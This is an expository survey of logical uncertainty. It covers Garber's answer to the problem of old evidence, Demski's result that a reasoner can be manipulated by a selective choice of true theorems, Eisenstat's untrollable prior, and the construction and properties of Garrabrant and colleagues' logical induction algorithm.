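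The scheme separates "h entails e" from the weaker "if h then e", which is false only when h is true and e is false. Someone who is certain of e must also be certain of "if h then e", whatever h is about, but may still be unsure whether e can be derived from h.

### Mercury's orbit

The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts a little with each orbit, and Newton's theory did not account for all of the shift. Astronomers had known this for more than half a century when Einstein showed, in 1915, that his new equations for gravity explained the discrepancy. Physicists took this as strong support for general relativity. Clark Glymour argued in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that Bayesians can't explain why it counts as support.

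If h is the theory and e is the fact about Mercury, then Pr(e) = 1 in 1915, because everyone already knew e. It follows that Pr(e | h) = 1 as well, and Bayes' theorem gives

Pr(h | e) = Pr(e | h) × Pr(h) / Pr(e) = Pr(h).

So the old evidence doesn't change confidence in the theory. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and it is a good test for any account of logical learning. Garber points out that Glymour's conclusion is sometimes right, because a scientist who designs a theory specifically to yield e shouldn't become more confident on finding that it does. Einstein, by contrast, became more confident because he discovered that his equations gave the right orbit. A logically omniscient Einstein would have known this as soon as he wrote the equations down.

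One way to model this discovery is to set Pr(e | h) to 1 on learning that h entails e, then adjust the other probabilities until they are coherent again. Good had suggested an approach like this. It fails the test because e was already certain, so Pr(e | h) was already 1. No probabilities need adjusting, and Einstein's derivation has no effect on his beliefs. Even when e is new, the method doesn't determine whether h should become more or less probable, since one can restore coherence in either direction.

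Conditioning on "h entails e" does better. Garber gives an example in which e is certain and the remaining probability divides as follows.

| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

At first, Pr(h) = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Learning that h entails e eliminates the right-hand column and raises Pr(h) to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, even though the orbit was already known.

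If the top row were instead 0.1 and 0.3 and the bottom row 0.3 and 0.3, the hypothesis would again start at 0.4 and the entailment at 0.4, but the derivation would lower the hypothesis to 0.25. In general, the derivation raises the probability of h exactly when the reasoner thinks h is more likely to entail e if h is true than if h is false. Garber admits he could not find an illuminating description of when this should hold. But it would hold for Einstein's theory, because a true theory of gravity that makes a definite prediction about Mercury has to predict the orbit astronomers observed, whereas a false one could predict any number of other orbits. So Garber's scheme allows the derivation to support the hypothesis and gives the condition under which it does, but a scientist has to look outside the scheme for a reason to think the condition holds.

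Critics' stronger objection concerns physicists today, who learned the derivation as students and so give probability 1 to both e and "h entails e". Neither can raise their confidence in h any further, yet they still call Mercury's orbit good evidence for general relativity. Garber separates this question from the one about Einstein in 1915 and assumes that some counterfactual answer will work. For example, e might support h because learning e would have raised a physicist's confidence in h if the physicist hadn't already known e. That answer must specify what else the physicist would have believed without knowing e, and Garber leaves those details open.

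Glymour had seen an early form of the proposal before publishing his book. He agreed that what matters is the discovery of a connection between the evidence and the theory, and later suggested that the history of Einstein's case fits Garber's analysis. But he thought degrees of belief were a by-product, and the interesting question was what sort of connection makes evidence support a theory. Garber replied that one also needs to know how much each connection should count. Garber's reply seems fair, since scientists don't give every successful derivation the same weight.

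### Misleading a reasoner with true theorems

Einstein's case involves one derivation, but a reasoner who does mathematics for years will condition on thousands of theorems, and the order in which it learns them matters a great deal. Demski's post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) describes a "troll" who never lies but chooses which theorems to reveal.

Suppose a reasoner gives probability 0.5 to an unproved sentence A and to a second sentence B, and considers them independent. There are then four equally likely possibilities: both are true, only A is, only B is, or neither is. "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so if the troll proves it, the reasoner eliminates the possibility that only A is true. A is true in one of the three that remain, so its probability falls to 1/3.

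Now the troll proves "A implies C", where C is another independent sentence at 0.5. This eliminates half of the remaining probability of A and none of the probability of "not A". The odds on A were 1 to 1, then 1 to 2, and are now 1 to 4, a probability of 1/5. Ten theorems of this kind would lower the probability of A from 1/2 to 1/1,025.

The troll can reverse direction at any time. A theorem of the form "not A implies D" removes half the probability of "not A", so the probability of A rises from 1/5 back to 1/3. A second such theorem raises it to 1/2, and two more raise it to 4/5.

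None of this gives the reasoner any information about A. The troll picks a B that he can already prove but announces only the weaker statement "A implies B", which is a theorem whenever B is, whatever A is. Had he announced B instead, the probability of A would have stayed at 0.5, because the reasoner considers A and B independent. If he announces B afterwards, the probability of A returns to 0.5.

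Each step is nevertheless a sensible response to what the reasoner has learned. Demski compares it to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, implies that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the size of the original. Someone who finds this hard to believe may reasonably become less confident in the axiom. The problem arises when the reasoner learns only the awkward consequences of a statement, or only those of its negation.

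### Why the troll never runs out of theorems

A cautious reasoner might hope that the troll will run out of useful theorems. Learning "A implies B" multiplies the odds on A by Pr(B | A), so the troll needs theorems that the reasoner considers doubtful given A. If the reasoner gave every theorem a high probability, the troll would have no useful theorems.

Demski shows that if A has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, some sequence of theorems will move it as low or as high as the troll wants. He credits the proof mainly to Garrabrant. The result covers any reasoner whose probabilities are computable, who respects "and", "or" and "not", and who gives no theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) a probability of 0.

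Suppose that, given A, every theorem had a probability of at least 51%. The negation of a theorem would then have at most 49%. So a program could take any sentence, calculate its probability given A to within half a percentage point, and answer "yes" if the result was above 50% and "no" otherwise. It would always halt, and would say yes to every theorem and no to every sentence that PA refutes. (Its answers about undecided sentences don't matter.)

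No program can answer yes or no for every sentence of arithmetic and always answer yes when Peano arithmetic (PA) proves the sentence and no when PA refutes it. If one existed, we could write another program, D, that contains a copy of its own text and runs the first program on the sentence "D prints 0". D would then print 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. PA can prove what any finite run of a program prints. So if the answer was yes, D prints 1 and PA refutes "D prints 0". If the answer was no, D prints 0 and PA proves the sentence. The first program is wrong in both cases.

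Some theorem therefore has a probability below 51% given A, and the same argument works for any figure above one half. The troll can find such a theorem by listing theorems and calculating the reasoner's probabilities for them. After the reasoner conditions on it, the new probabilities are still computable. They still give every theorem a positive probability, because any two theorems joined by "and" make another theorem, which had a positive probability before the update. The three conditions therefore still hold, and the troll can repeat the process. To raise the probability of A, the troll applies the same method to "not A".

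The result depends on the reasoner being computable. The troll cannot manipulate a coherent distribution over PA, because it already gives every theorem probability 1, but no program can compute such a distribution. A computable reasoner must be uncertain about some theorems, and the troll can exploit each of them.

The troll doesn't need to halve the odds each time, either. In a follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski argues that a troll with less computing power, who can find only theorems that shift the odds less, may still succeed. If each theorem had a probability of 90% given A, for instance, 44 of them would move even odds on A to worse than 100 to 1 against.

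### Ways out that don't quite work

The troll's manipulation matters even if one doesn't care about sentences that PA never settles. The probability of any other sentence will eventually reach 0 or 1, when a proof or refutation arrives, but the troll can manipulate it until then. The reasoner might put the odds at a million to one against A the day before someone proves it, despite having learned only true theorems.

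This can also happen without malice. A mathematician who dislikes a conjecture may spend years deriving its strange consequences and never look for strange consequences of its negation. Demski considers this the main worry, since it suggests that a reasoner needs principles for choosing what to prove next. A reader of his post noted that if every theorem "A implies B" came with a matching "not A implies C", the belief in A would only move back and forth within a limited range. With the numbers above, it would alternate between 1/2 and 1/3. That might be tolerable, but a theory of reasoning shouldn't have to rely on a theorem prover that supplies such matching theorems.

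Demski had originally hoped that conditioning on "t is provable" instead of t would help, which is close to Garber's idea of treating an entailment as a fact in its own right. Demski wanted an agent to respond to a new theorem in the way it would have endorsed before seeing the proof, as conditioning guarantees in ordinary cases. But he proves that the troll can use a similar trick against this kind of updating too. He also shows that, for some sentences the reasoner never settles, the troll can insert extra theorems into any planned sequence so that the reasoner's beliefs swing between close to 0 and close to 1 forever.

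Conditioning on proofs makes an agent easier to manipulate, but an agent that doesn't condition on them may expect to do better by rewriting itself into one that does. Demski found this concerning but "not yet totally damning". In a later post, *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he came to doubt several of the assumptions behind the approach.

A more promising suggestion, from someone at MIRI, was that the reasoner had ignored where the information came from. A person who sees twenty red balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether somebody picked them at random or was looking for red ones. Similarly, a reasoner who expects a run of theorems against A has no reason to change its belief in A when the run appears. Demski said at the time that he hadn't worked out a good way to model this.

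### The untrollable prior

Sam Eisenstat found one, which Demski presented in January 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It starts from a simplified version of Demski's random theories, which discards a sentence only if it contradicts the earlier ones by the rules of "and", "or" and "not" alone. A program can check this with a truth table, though perhaps slowly, so it can calculate the resulting probabilities to any precision. Let μ(S) be the fixed positive probability of drawing the sentence S.

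Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the order of the draws as the order in which theorems are announced. When the fifth theorem is announced, the reasoner conditions on that sentence having been drawn fifth, not merely on its being true. The reasoner's probability for A is then the chance that A will appear somewhere in the sequence if the drawing continues from that point.

Suppose that the troll announces "A implies B". This still makes some difference, because a later draw of "not B" would now rule A out. But A could also be the very next sentence drawn. As long as nothing announced so far contradicts it, the chance of that is at least μ(A), however many implications the troll has piled up. The next sentence could equally be "not A". So until the announcements settle the matter, the probability of A stays between

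μ(A) and 1 − μ(not A).

If μ(A) and μ(not A) are both 2%, for example, no choice of theorems can push A below 2% or above 98%.

The beliefs also converge. Suppose an undecided sentence A has μ(A) = 1%, and a finite set containing A is large enough that each draw has only a 0.01% chance of picking a sentence outside it. The sentences in the set have only finitely many logical relations among them, so the announcements eventually stop revealing new ones. After that, a later theorem can affect A only through sentences outside the set. But A is a hundred times likelier to be drawn than all of those sentences together, so the process will almost certainly draw A, or settle it using other sentences in the set, before it draws one from outside. Further theorems can therefore move the probability of A by only about 1%, and choosing a larger set can make this figure arbitrarily small.

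By the same argument, the final beliefs depend only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. If every theorem of PA is eventually announced, Eisenstat's construction converges to a coherent distribution over PA, and the reasoner never has to compute that distribution.

The protection is weak for most sentences. A reader of Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objected that the sentences' chances of being drawn add up to 1, so fewer than 1,000 sentences can have a chance above 0.1%. For nearly all the others, the bounds allow the probability to swing from below 0.1% to above 99.9%. This is especially odd for families of similar sentences, such as "n has property Q" for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where a few members get useful bounds and the rest get almost none. Convergence means that the swings eventually die down for each sentence, but it doesn't guarantee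 how soon.

The prior also assumes that the announcements come from μ, whatever they look like. If a troll has announced a thousand theorems of the form "A implies something", the reasoner still expects the next sentence to be an ordinary draw from μ. In the same discussion, a commenter compared the reasoner to a person who watches someone pick out blue blocks one after another and never starts to expect that the next one will be blue. So Eisenstat's reasoner resists the troll without noticing it, and can't learn what sort of theorem tends to come next. Demski still regarded logical induction as the gold standard for logical uncertainty. It is also untrollable, but it is not exactly a Bayesian probability distribution.

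## Logical induction: beliefs as market prices

Hacking, Garber, Demski and Eisenstat each proposed a way to revise beliefs as a reasoner learns new theorems. In logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues instead start from a condition on the whole history of a reasoner's beliefs. Roughly, nobody with limited computing time should be able to make unlimited money by betting against those beliefs. Any method of forming beliefs is acceptable if the resulting history meets this condition.

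Garrabrant and his co-authors collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner with limited computing power. They designed their algorithm around only two of them: a program can calculate the probabilities, and nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice. Ten of the others then follow as theorems.

### Prices, theorems and open worlds

As in the Dutch book argument, probabilities serve as prices. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and a reasoner who gives φ a probability of 0.4 must buy and sell such shares at 40 cents.

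The reasoner posts a new list of prices every day. Formally, a market is a sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, …, where Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n. Each price is a fraction between 0 and 1, and a program must be able to calculate all of them. The definition doesn't require the prices on a given day to be consistent with each other, so a market may price both φ and "not φ" at 0.8.

Garrabrant and colleagues picture a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Each cell records how strongly the reasoner believes that sentence on that day. This separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. Most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to stop and count if the sum has seventeen ones. The cell for the claim that the longer sum is even should show what the reasoner believes before counting.

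Theorems come from a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite set of sentences Dₙ on each day n and never withdraws one. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) with a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a public database where mathematicians deposit machine-checked proofs. The reasoner's task is to price sentences well long before the process outputs them.

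In this framework, a world assigns true or false to every sentence. On day n, a world is still open if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". An open world can make "every number has property Q" true and "7 has property Q" false until the deductive process outputs the logical axiom that connects them. These worlds resemble Hacking's, which stay possible until the reasoner learns enough to rule them out. The requirement is weak enough that a program can always use a truth table to check it for any finite list of sentences.

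### What a trader may do

A trader places one order a day. For example, suppose φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, and a trader buys three shares of φ and sells two of ψ. It pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents, so the definition records the order as

−0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ.

This order is worth 40 cents in a world where both sentences are true. It is worth $2.40 if only φ is true and loses $2.60 if only ψ is true. Replacing φ and ψ with the day's prices always gives zero.

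The size of an order may depend on the prices, so each day a trader writes down a formula. For example, one trader compares the price of φ with that of "not not φ", which is logically equivalent. It buys shares of the cheaper one and sells equally many of the more expensive one. The number of shares it trades each way equals the price difference in dollars. If φ costs 50 cents and "not not φ" costs 30, the trader buys 0.2 shares of "not not φ", sells 0.2 shares of φ, and makes 4 cents in every open world.

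This trader profits without knowing what φ says. Garrabrant and his co-authors think this helps explain why their approach works. Many prediction methods combine experts' forecasts, but a trader can contribute without forecasting anything, by finding a single inconsistency among the current prices.

Traders also have limited computing time. The criterion considers only polynomial-time traders. A trader can take more steps to write its formula each day, but the number of steps for day n must grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, note that polynomial time isn't crucial. A stricter limit on the traders would make the reasoner less capable but faster.

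### Unlimited gains from limited risk

We measure a trader's performance up to day n by adding up its orders and calculating what the total is worth in each world still open on that day. A trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and all the worlds open on each day, have a lower limit, which bounds its possible losses, but no upper limit.

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the sentence enters the deductive process on day 10, the trader's largest possible loss is $4.50, on day 9, when its nine shares might still be worthless. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in every open world. The trader is $5 ahead that day and $50 ahead on day 100, and its gains grow without limit.

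A trader can also exploit a market using sentences that no proof ever settles. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but can't prove or refute either sentence alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, at least one of the two is true in every open world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase indefinitely.

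A trader can exploit the market even if it is never sure of making a profit. Suppose PA neither proves nor disproves φ, and φ's price sinks towards zero. A trader buys one share when the price falls to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on, so it never spends more than $1 in total. Since PA never disproves φ, on every day some open world makes φ true, and in those worlds the total value of the trader's shares grows without limit.

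Under the logical induction criterion, a market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

### A weaker ban on Dutch books

Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) describes the criterion as a weak "no Dutch book" condition. A bookie with limited computing time can't win arbitrarily large sums from the reasoner without taking arbitrarily large risks. The classical condition rules out any guaranteed loss, even of two cents, and lets the bookie know any amount of mathematics.

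The bookie who has calculated the 87,653rd digit of π can still buy a share in the right answer at 10 cents and make 90 cents. This bookie is a trading program with that one digit written into it. A program can hold only finitely many such facts, and winning a finite amount from them doesn't count as exploiting the market. To exploit it, the program would have to keep finding mispriced sentences forever within its time limit. But the reasoner can't leave the digit at 10 cents forever, because once the digit was proved, the bookie could make another 90 cents every day by buying another share.

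Unlike the classical condition, the new criterion distinguishes a reasoner who puts 10% on each possible digit from one who puts 99% on a 9 for no reason. If a reasoner prices "the nth digit of π is a 9" at 99 cents for every large n, a trader can sell those shares. About one in ten of the digits computed so far is a 9. If that continues, the trader makes about 89 cents a share on average. A reasoner who charges 10 cents is safe from exploitation unless some fast method predicts the digits.

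But we can't use the criterion to judge whether a particular belief is reasonable today. A reasoner could assign 99% probability to a 9 for each of the first million digits it considers and still be a logical inductor, as long as its later prices were good enough.

### Buying theorems at 40 cents

An example shows how the criterion forces prices to improve. Suppose a program takes longer to run on larger inputs but always prints an even number. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program prints an even number". Each φₙ is a theorem, because running the program on input n proves it. A trader can write φₙ down quickly without running the program. Suppose the deductive process proves φₙ on day 10n, and the market prices each φₙ at 40 cents on day n.

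A trader buys one share of φ₁ on day 1 and waits for its proof before buying anything else. When the proof arrives on day 10, the trader buys a share of φ₁₀, and it keeps waiting for each proof before buying the next share. The total value of its trades after each purchase is as follows.

| Day | Proof that arrives | Share it buys | Worst open world | Best open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | φ₁ | −$0.40 | $0.60 |
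| 10 | φ₁ | φ₁₀ | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| 100 | φ₁₀ | φ₁₀₀ | $0.80 | $1.80 |
| 1,000 | φ₁₀₀ | φ₁₀₀₀ | $1.40 | $2.40 |

Each proof makes a 40-cent share worth a dollar, so the trader gains 60 cents. It never risks more than its first 40 cents and its gains have no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

The waiting matters because a trader that bought a share every day would not exploit the market under the definition. It would have spent $400 by day 1,000, when only 100 of its 1,000 sentences had been proved. In the worst open world it would be $300 down, and this loss would keep growing without limit, even though all its shares would eventually pay.

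The deductive process may be too slow for a polynomial-time trader to run up to the current day, so the trader can't always tell whether a proof has arrived. Garrabrant and colleagues have the trader spend a limited number of steps each day checking for a proof and treat a sentence as unproved until a check succeeds. This may delay the next purchase but never prevents it.

A logical inductor therefore can't keep charging 40 cents, or even 90 cents, since the trader would still make 10 cents a share. The same argument works for any price below $1. For example, if φₙ cost less than 99 cents on day n for infinitely many n, the trader could make at least a cent a share infinitely often. So the price of φₙ on day n must approach $1 as n grows, even though the proof won't arrive until day 10n.

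The conclusion would be the same if proofs took far longer. If the proof of φₙ arrived on day 2ⁿ, the trader would buy on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and not again until day 2^65,536. Its gains would still have no upper limit, so the prices would still have to approach $1 eventually, though the criterion doesn't limit how long this takes.

### A sentence about its own price

The definition also requires a trader's orders to change continuously with prices. A small enough change in prices must cause only a small change in the number of shares the trader buys or sells.

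To see why, consider the sentence χ, which means "I am true if and only if my price today is below 50 cents". PA can express χ because it can describe the program that calculates the prices, and logicians have a standard technique for making a sentence refer to itself. If the price of χ is below 50 cents, χ is true and a share is worth $1. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and a share is worth nothing. So any price differs from the share's value by at least 50 cents.

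Suppose a trader could buy one share of χ whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. It would make at least 50 cents at any price. Each day has its own version of χ, and PA eventually proves or disproves each one, because running the market's program reveals the price. If the trader waited for each answer before betting again, it would exploit every possible market, so no logical inductor could exist.

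The continuity requirement excludes this trader. A trader may buy a full share at 49 cents and sell a full share at 51 cents, but its order must be zero at some price in between. For example, it might buy a tenth of a share at 49.9 cents, sell a tenth of a share at 50.1 cents, and do nothing at 50 cents. If the market price is 50 cents, χ is false and the price is badly wrong, but the continuous trader makes no profit from the error. A trader that switches from buying to selling over a much narrower range of prices still has some price at which it does nothing.

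Garrabrant and his co-authors interpret the requirement as giving traders only finite-precision access to the prices. In their analogy, a friend with a very accurate brain scanner asks you how likely it is that "you will give this claim a probability below 80% at 10am tomorrow". If you become sure it is true, your probability is too high for it to be true, and if you become sure it is false, your probability is low enough to make it true. The best you can do is give it a probability so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will read it as below 80%. The market likewise keeps the price of χ very close to 50 cents.

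The rule excludes the bookie who would have won. If that bookie were allowed, every reasoner would fail the standard, which was the problem with the original Dutch book condition. The trader from the worked example can follow the rule by buying a full share at 98 cents or less, a fraction of a share between 98 and 99 cents, and nothing at 99 cents or more.

The time limit on traders is needed as well as continuity. A trader with enough time could run the market's program, find out what χ will cost today, and place the fixed order "buy one share" or "sell one share". A fixed order doesn't depend on prices, so it is continuous, and the trader would make at least 50 cents every time. A logical inductor over PA must take more than polynomial time to calculate its prices, since otherwise a polynomial-time trader could do this.

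### Prices that one trader can't beat

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one for any deductive process. The first part of their algorithm, MarketMaker, takes a single trader's formula for the day as input and then sets the prices.

Suppose the trader deals in one sentence and orders 7 − 10p shares at a price of p dollars, where a negative number means selling. MarketMaker can set the price at 70 cents, where the trader orders nothing. If the trader instead buys one share at any price, MarketMaker can charge $1, and the trader can't gain because a share is never worth more than that. Likewise, a trader that always sells can't gain if the price is zero.

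One rule covers all these cases. It raises the price by the number of shares the trader wants to buy, or lowers it by the number the trader wants to sell, keeping it between $0 and $1. Adding shares to dollars is odd, as the paper notes, but it works. If the rule leaves a price unchanged, then at that price the trader is either not trading, buying at $1, or selling at $0.

With several sentences, the trader's order for each may depend on all the prices, so correcting one price can make the others wrong. The prices of two sentences form a point in a square, and those of three form a point in a cube. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous rule that maps a cube of any finite dimension into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The rule for adjusting prices is continuous because the trader's orders are, so it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader can't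 gain in any world, even a logically impossible one.

These exact prices may not be fractions, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find them. On day n, MarketMaker therefore tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the day's order gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. Continuity guarantees that such a list exists close to the exact prices. Only the sentences in the order matter, so each check is finite. The trader's total gain stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so it never exploits the market.

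### Budgets and the trading firm

A logical inductor has to withstand infinitely many traders at once. Setting prices against their combined orders would not be enough, because one trader's losses could offset another's gains. If one trader makes $1 a day and another loses $1 a day, the two together break even, but the first is exploiting the market.

The second part of the algorithm, Budgeter, prevents this by limiting each trader's losses. Suppose a trader with a budget of $5 is already $3 down in some open world, and today's order could lose another $4 there. If this is the worst case, Budgeter halves the order, so that the trader can't be more than $5 down, and cancels all its later orders. If a trader's possible losses never reach $5, Budgeter doesn't change its orders. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so some whole-dollar budget is large enough to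 leave its orders unchanged.

The third part, TradingFirm, combines the budgeted traders. It first needs a list of all the polynomial-time traders, but no program can always determine whether another program runs in polynomial time. TradingFirm therefore pairs every program with every polynomial time limit, which gives a list that includes every polynomial-time trader. If a program hasn't produced a valid order when its time runs out, it makes no trade that day.

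Trader number k starts trading on day k. Nobody knows in advance what budget it needs, so the firm includes a copy of it with every budget of b = 1, 2, 3, … dollars and multiplies that copy's orders by

1/2^(k+b).

A copy with budget b can therefore cost the firm at most b/2^(k+b) dollars, and these amounts add up to $2 over all traders and budgets. (The firm can still calculate its order each day. Only n traders are active on day n, and any budget larger than a trader could possibly have lost by then has the same effect.)

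If some trader exploited the market, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on all the other traders combined. The firm's own gains would then be unlimited, so it would exploit the market too.

Each day, the complete algorithm has the firm write its order formula, then uses MarketMaker to set that day's prices against it. The firm's total gain stays below $1, so it doesn't exploit the market, and therefore neither does any polynomial-time trader. A commenter on Yuan's post calls the firm a "super-bookie", which is computable but not efficiently so.

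Individual traders can still win and lose, because MarketMaker only has to balance the firm's combined order. Suppose there were two traders, with weights of 1/4 and 1/8. At a price of p dollars, the first orders 0.9 − p shares of φ and the second orders 0.3 − p. At 70 cents, the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.4. Multiplied by their weights, both orders come to 0.05 shares, so the firm's order is zero and MarketMaker can choose this price. The price is an average of the two traders' preferred prices, 90 cents and 30 cents, with twice as much weight on the first.

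If φ then turns out to be a theorem, the first trader has made money and the second has lost it, so the first can risk more on later orders. This is how theorems affect prices. MarketMaker does not use the deductive process, but Budgeter uses it to determine which worlds have not been ruled out, and so how much each trader could have lost. Neither needs the meaning of the sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the algorithm receives only messages like "#92305 or #19666 is true", where each number stands for a basic sentence.

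### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and his co-authors designed the algorithm to make the proofs clear and did not try to make it fast. They give no definite running time, because it depends on the order in which the firm lists its traders and MarketMaker tries its fractions. But MarketMaker's search is clearly hopeless in practice. Even if prices were limited to whole cents, ten sentences would have more than 10²⁰ possible price lists, and MarketMaker would have to check each one against up to 1,024 combinations of true and false.

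The algorithm may also need a very long time to learn. The trader that bought theorems at 40 cents never risked more than 40 cents, so a budget of $1 is enough for it. If it were number 14 on the firm's list, the firm would give its orders a weight of 1/2¹⁵, or 1/32,768. The firm never gains more than $1 and never loses more than $2 on the other traders, so this trader can't make more than $3 × 32,768 = $98,304. Its profit is 60 cents a share, so under this bound the market could sell it 163,840 theorems at 40 cents before the price had to rise.

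Position 14 is also very optimistic. If the list orders programs by length, a 300-bit program is at around position 2³⁰⁰, and the limit on its gains is correspondingly larger. The proof doesn't guarantee any useful speed, but the market might do much better, since other traders may exploit the same pattern, and Garrabrant and colleagues say a cleverer trader could exploit the low prices faster.

A faster algorithm would not completely solve the problem. Garrabrant et al. expect a trade-off between the time spent calculating each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to settle, but leave its exact form open. They also prove that, for any logical inductor over a theory such as PA, no program can calculate how long a theorem's price will take to get close to $1 and stay there.

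Suppose such a program existed. Given any sentence and any margin, it would name a day after which the price must stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then find out whether an arbitrary sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

- One search looks for a proof of φ.
- The other looks for a margin and a day after the named deadline on which the price of φ is still too low.

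If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it isn't, the price of φ settles below $1 (by another of the paper's theorems), so the second search eventually succeeds. Either way, we would find out in finite time whether φ is a theorem. But theoremhood in PA is not computable, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

Mercier and colleagues' objection to limit-computable beliefs therefore still applies to logical inductors. But the logical induction criterion also constrains the prices of sentences long before they are proved, as in the example of the theorems priced at 40 cents. Demski's sampling procedure had no such guarantee.

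Garrabrant and his co-authors call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compare it with Solomonoff induction. That method is uncomputable, but its basic idea of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in statistics and machine learning. They hope logical induction will be similarly useful. In 2016 they left open whether a version with a small set of fast traders and approximate prices would work well in some limited area of mathematics.

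## What logical inductors learn and what they do not

Before they had the logical induction criterion, Garrabrant and several co-authors solved two parts of the problem with separate algorithms. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives the example of someone choosing between two sorting methods, quicksort and mergesort, for a particular dataset. Running both would show which is faster but defeat the purpose of choosing. A reasoner can instead use logical relations between claims ("they can't both be the faster one") and the record of similar cases ("quicksort usually wins"). One algorithm learned such relations and the other learned such frequencies, but nobody could see how to combine them.

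### Making probabilities add up before the proof

If a program can print only one number, the probabilities of "it prints 0" and "it prints 1" should add up to at most 1 long before anyone has run it. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, turned this idea into a requirement on any program that produces better and better probabilities in stages. They call a sequence of sentences quickly computable if a program can write down the nth one in polynomial time, however long its proof may be. The program's probabilities are inductively coherent if they meet three conditions:

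- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
- If each sentence in a quickly computable sequence provably implies the next, the probability of the nth sentence at stage n converges.
- If three quickly computable sequences φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ are such that, for every n, the theory proves that exactly one of the three sentences is true, then their probabilities at stage n tend to a total of 1.

The results below follow mostly from the condition on triples. If every φₙ is a theorem, and ψₙ and χₙ are both "0=1", then exactly one of the three is true. The probabilities of the two contradictions tend to 0, so the probability of φₙ at stage n must tend to 1. A similar substitution shows that provably equivalent sentences end up with the same probability. The conditions also cover single sentences, because repeating one sentence forever gives a quickly computable sequence. It follows that the final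 probabilities are coherent.

The algorithm that meets these conditions is a variant of Demski's random theories. It draws random programs instead of random sentences, and accepts or rejects all the claims a program prints together. At stage n it draws 2ⁿ programs, runs each for 2ⁿ steps, and searches proofs of up to 2ⁿ symbols for contradictions.

Suppose a short program prints only theorems, such as "machine M prints an even number on input n" for every n. At late stages, the process will almost certainly have drawn this program early on and had time to discard any earlier list that contradicts the program's output. The process therefore accepts every sentence the program has printed, including those with proofs far too long to find.

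This method has no obvious way to learn a frequency. Each run of the process eventually keeps either "this digit of π is a 7" or its negation, and nothing makes it keep the first in one run out of ten. Garrabrant and colleagues say they have no reason to expect an inductively coherent program to assign a 10% probability to the digit being a 7.

### The leading digit of a number too large to compute

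In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) had already proposed a test for learning frequencies. It uses numbers written with arrows, where one arrow means raising to a power and each further arrow means repeating the previous operation. So 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know the first digit of 3↑↑↑3.

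Still, every number in this sequence is a power of 3, and the leading digits of the powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law. Under this law, the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30.1% for a 1 and 4.6% for a 9. Someone who can't compute the numbers should therefore assign a probability of about 30.1% to "the leading digit is 1". A program passes the Benford test if it stays within a set time limit and the probabilities it gives this statement along the sequence tend to log₁₀(2), or about 0.30103.

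A programmer could cheat by writing 0.30103 into the program. The general version of the test prevents this by requiring the right probability for every sequence that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. To define "looks like", Garrabrant and colleagues consider all the programs that might pick out a part of the sequence within the time limit. If a program k bits long picks out m sentences, and a fraction r of them are true, then r must stay close to the sequence's frequency p:

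|r − p| < c × k × √(log log m) / √m,

where c is a constant for the whole sequence. Longer programs get more leeway, since among many complicated selection rules some will pick out an unusual sample by luck. Real coin tosses would almost surely satisfy this condition for some c. That the leading digits of the arrow numbers satisfy it is a conjecture.

To predict whether a sentence is true from similar sentences, the algorithm has to determine which ones count as similar. It tests many candidate probabilities, each against pairs of classes that include the sentence in question. One class in each pair is called the challenger and the other the defender. The algorithm takes the sentences in both classes that it has already proved or disproved, and compares the fraction that are true with the candidate probability. It penalises complicated defenders, discounts complicated challengers, and outputs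 the candidate that holds up best against its strongest challenger.

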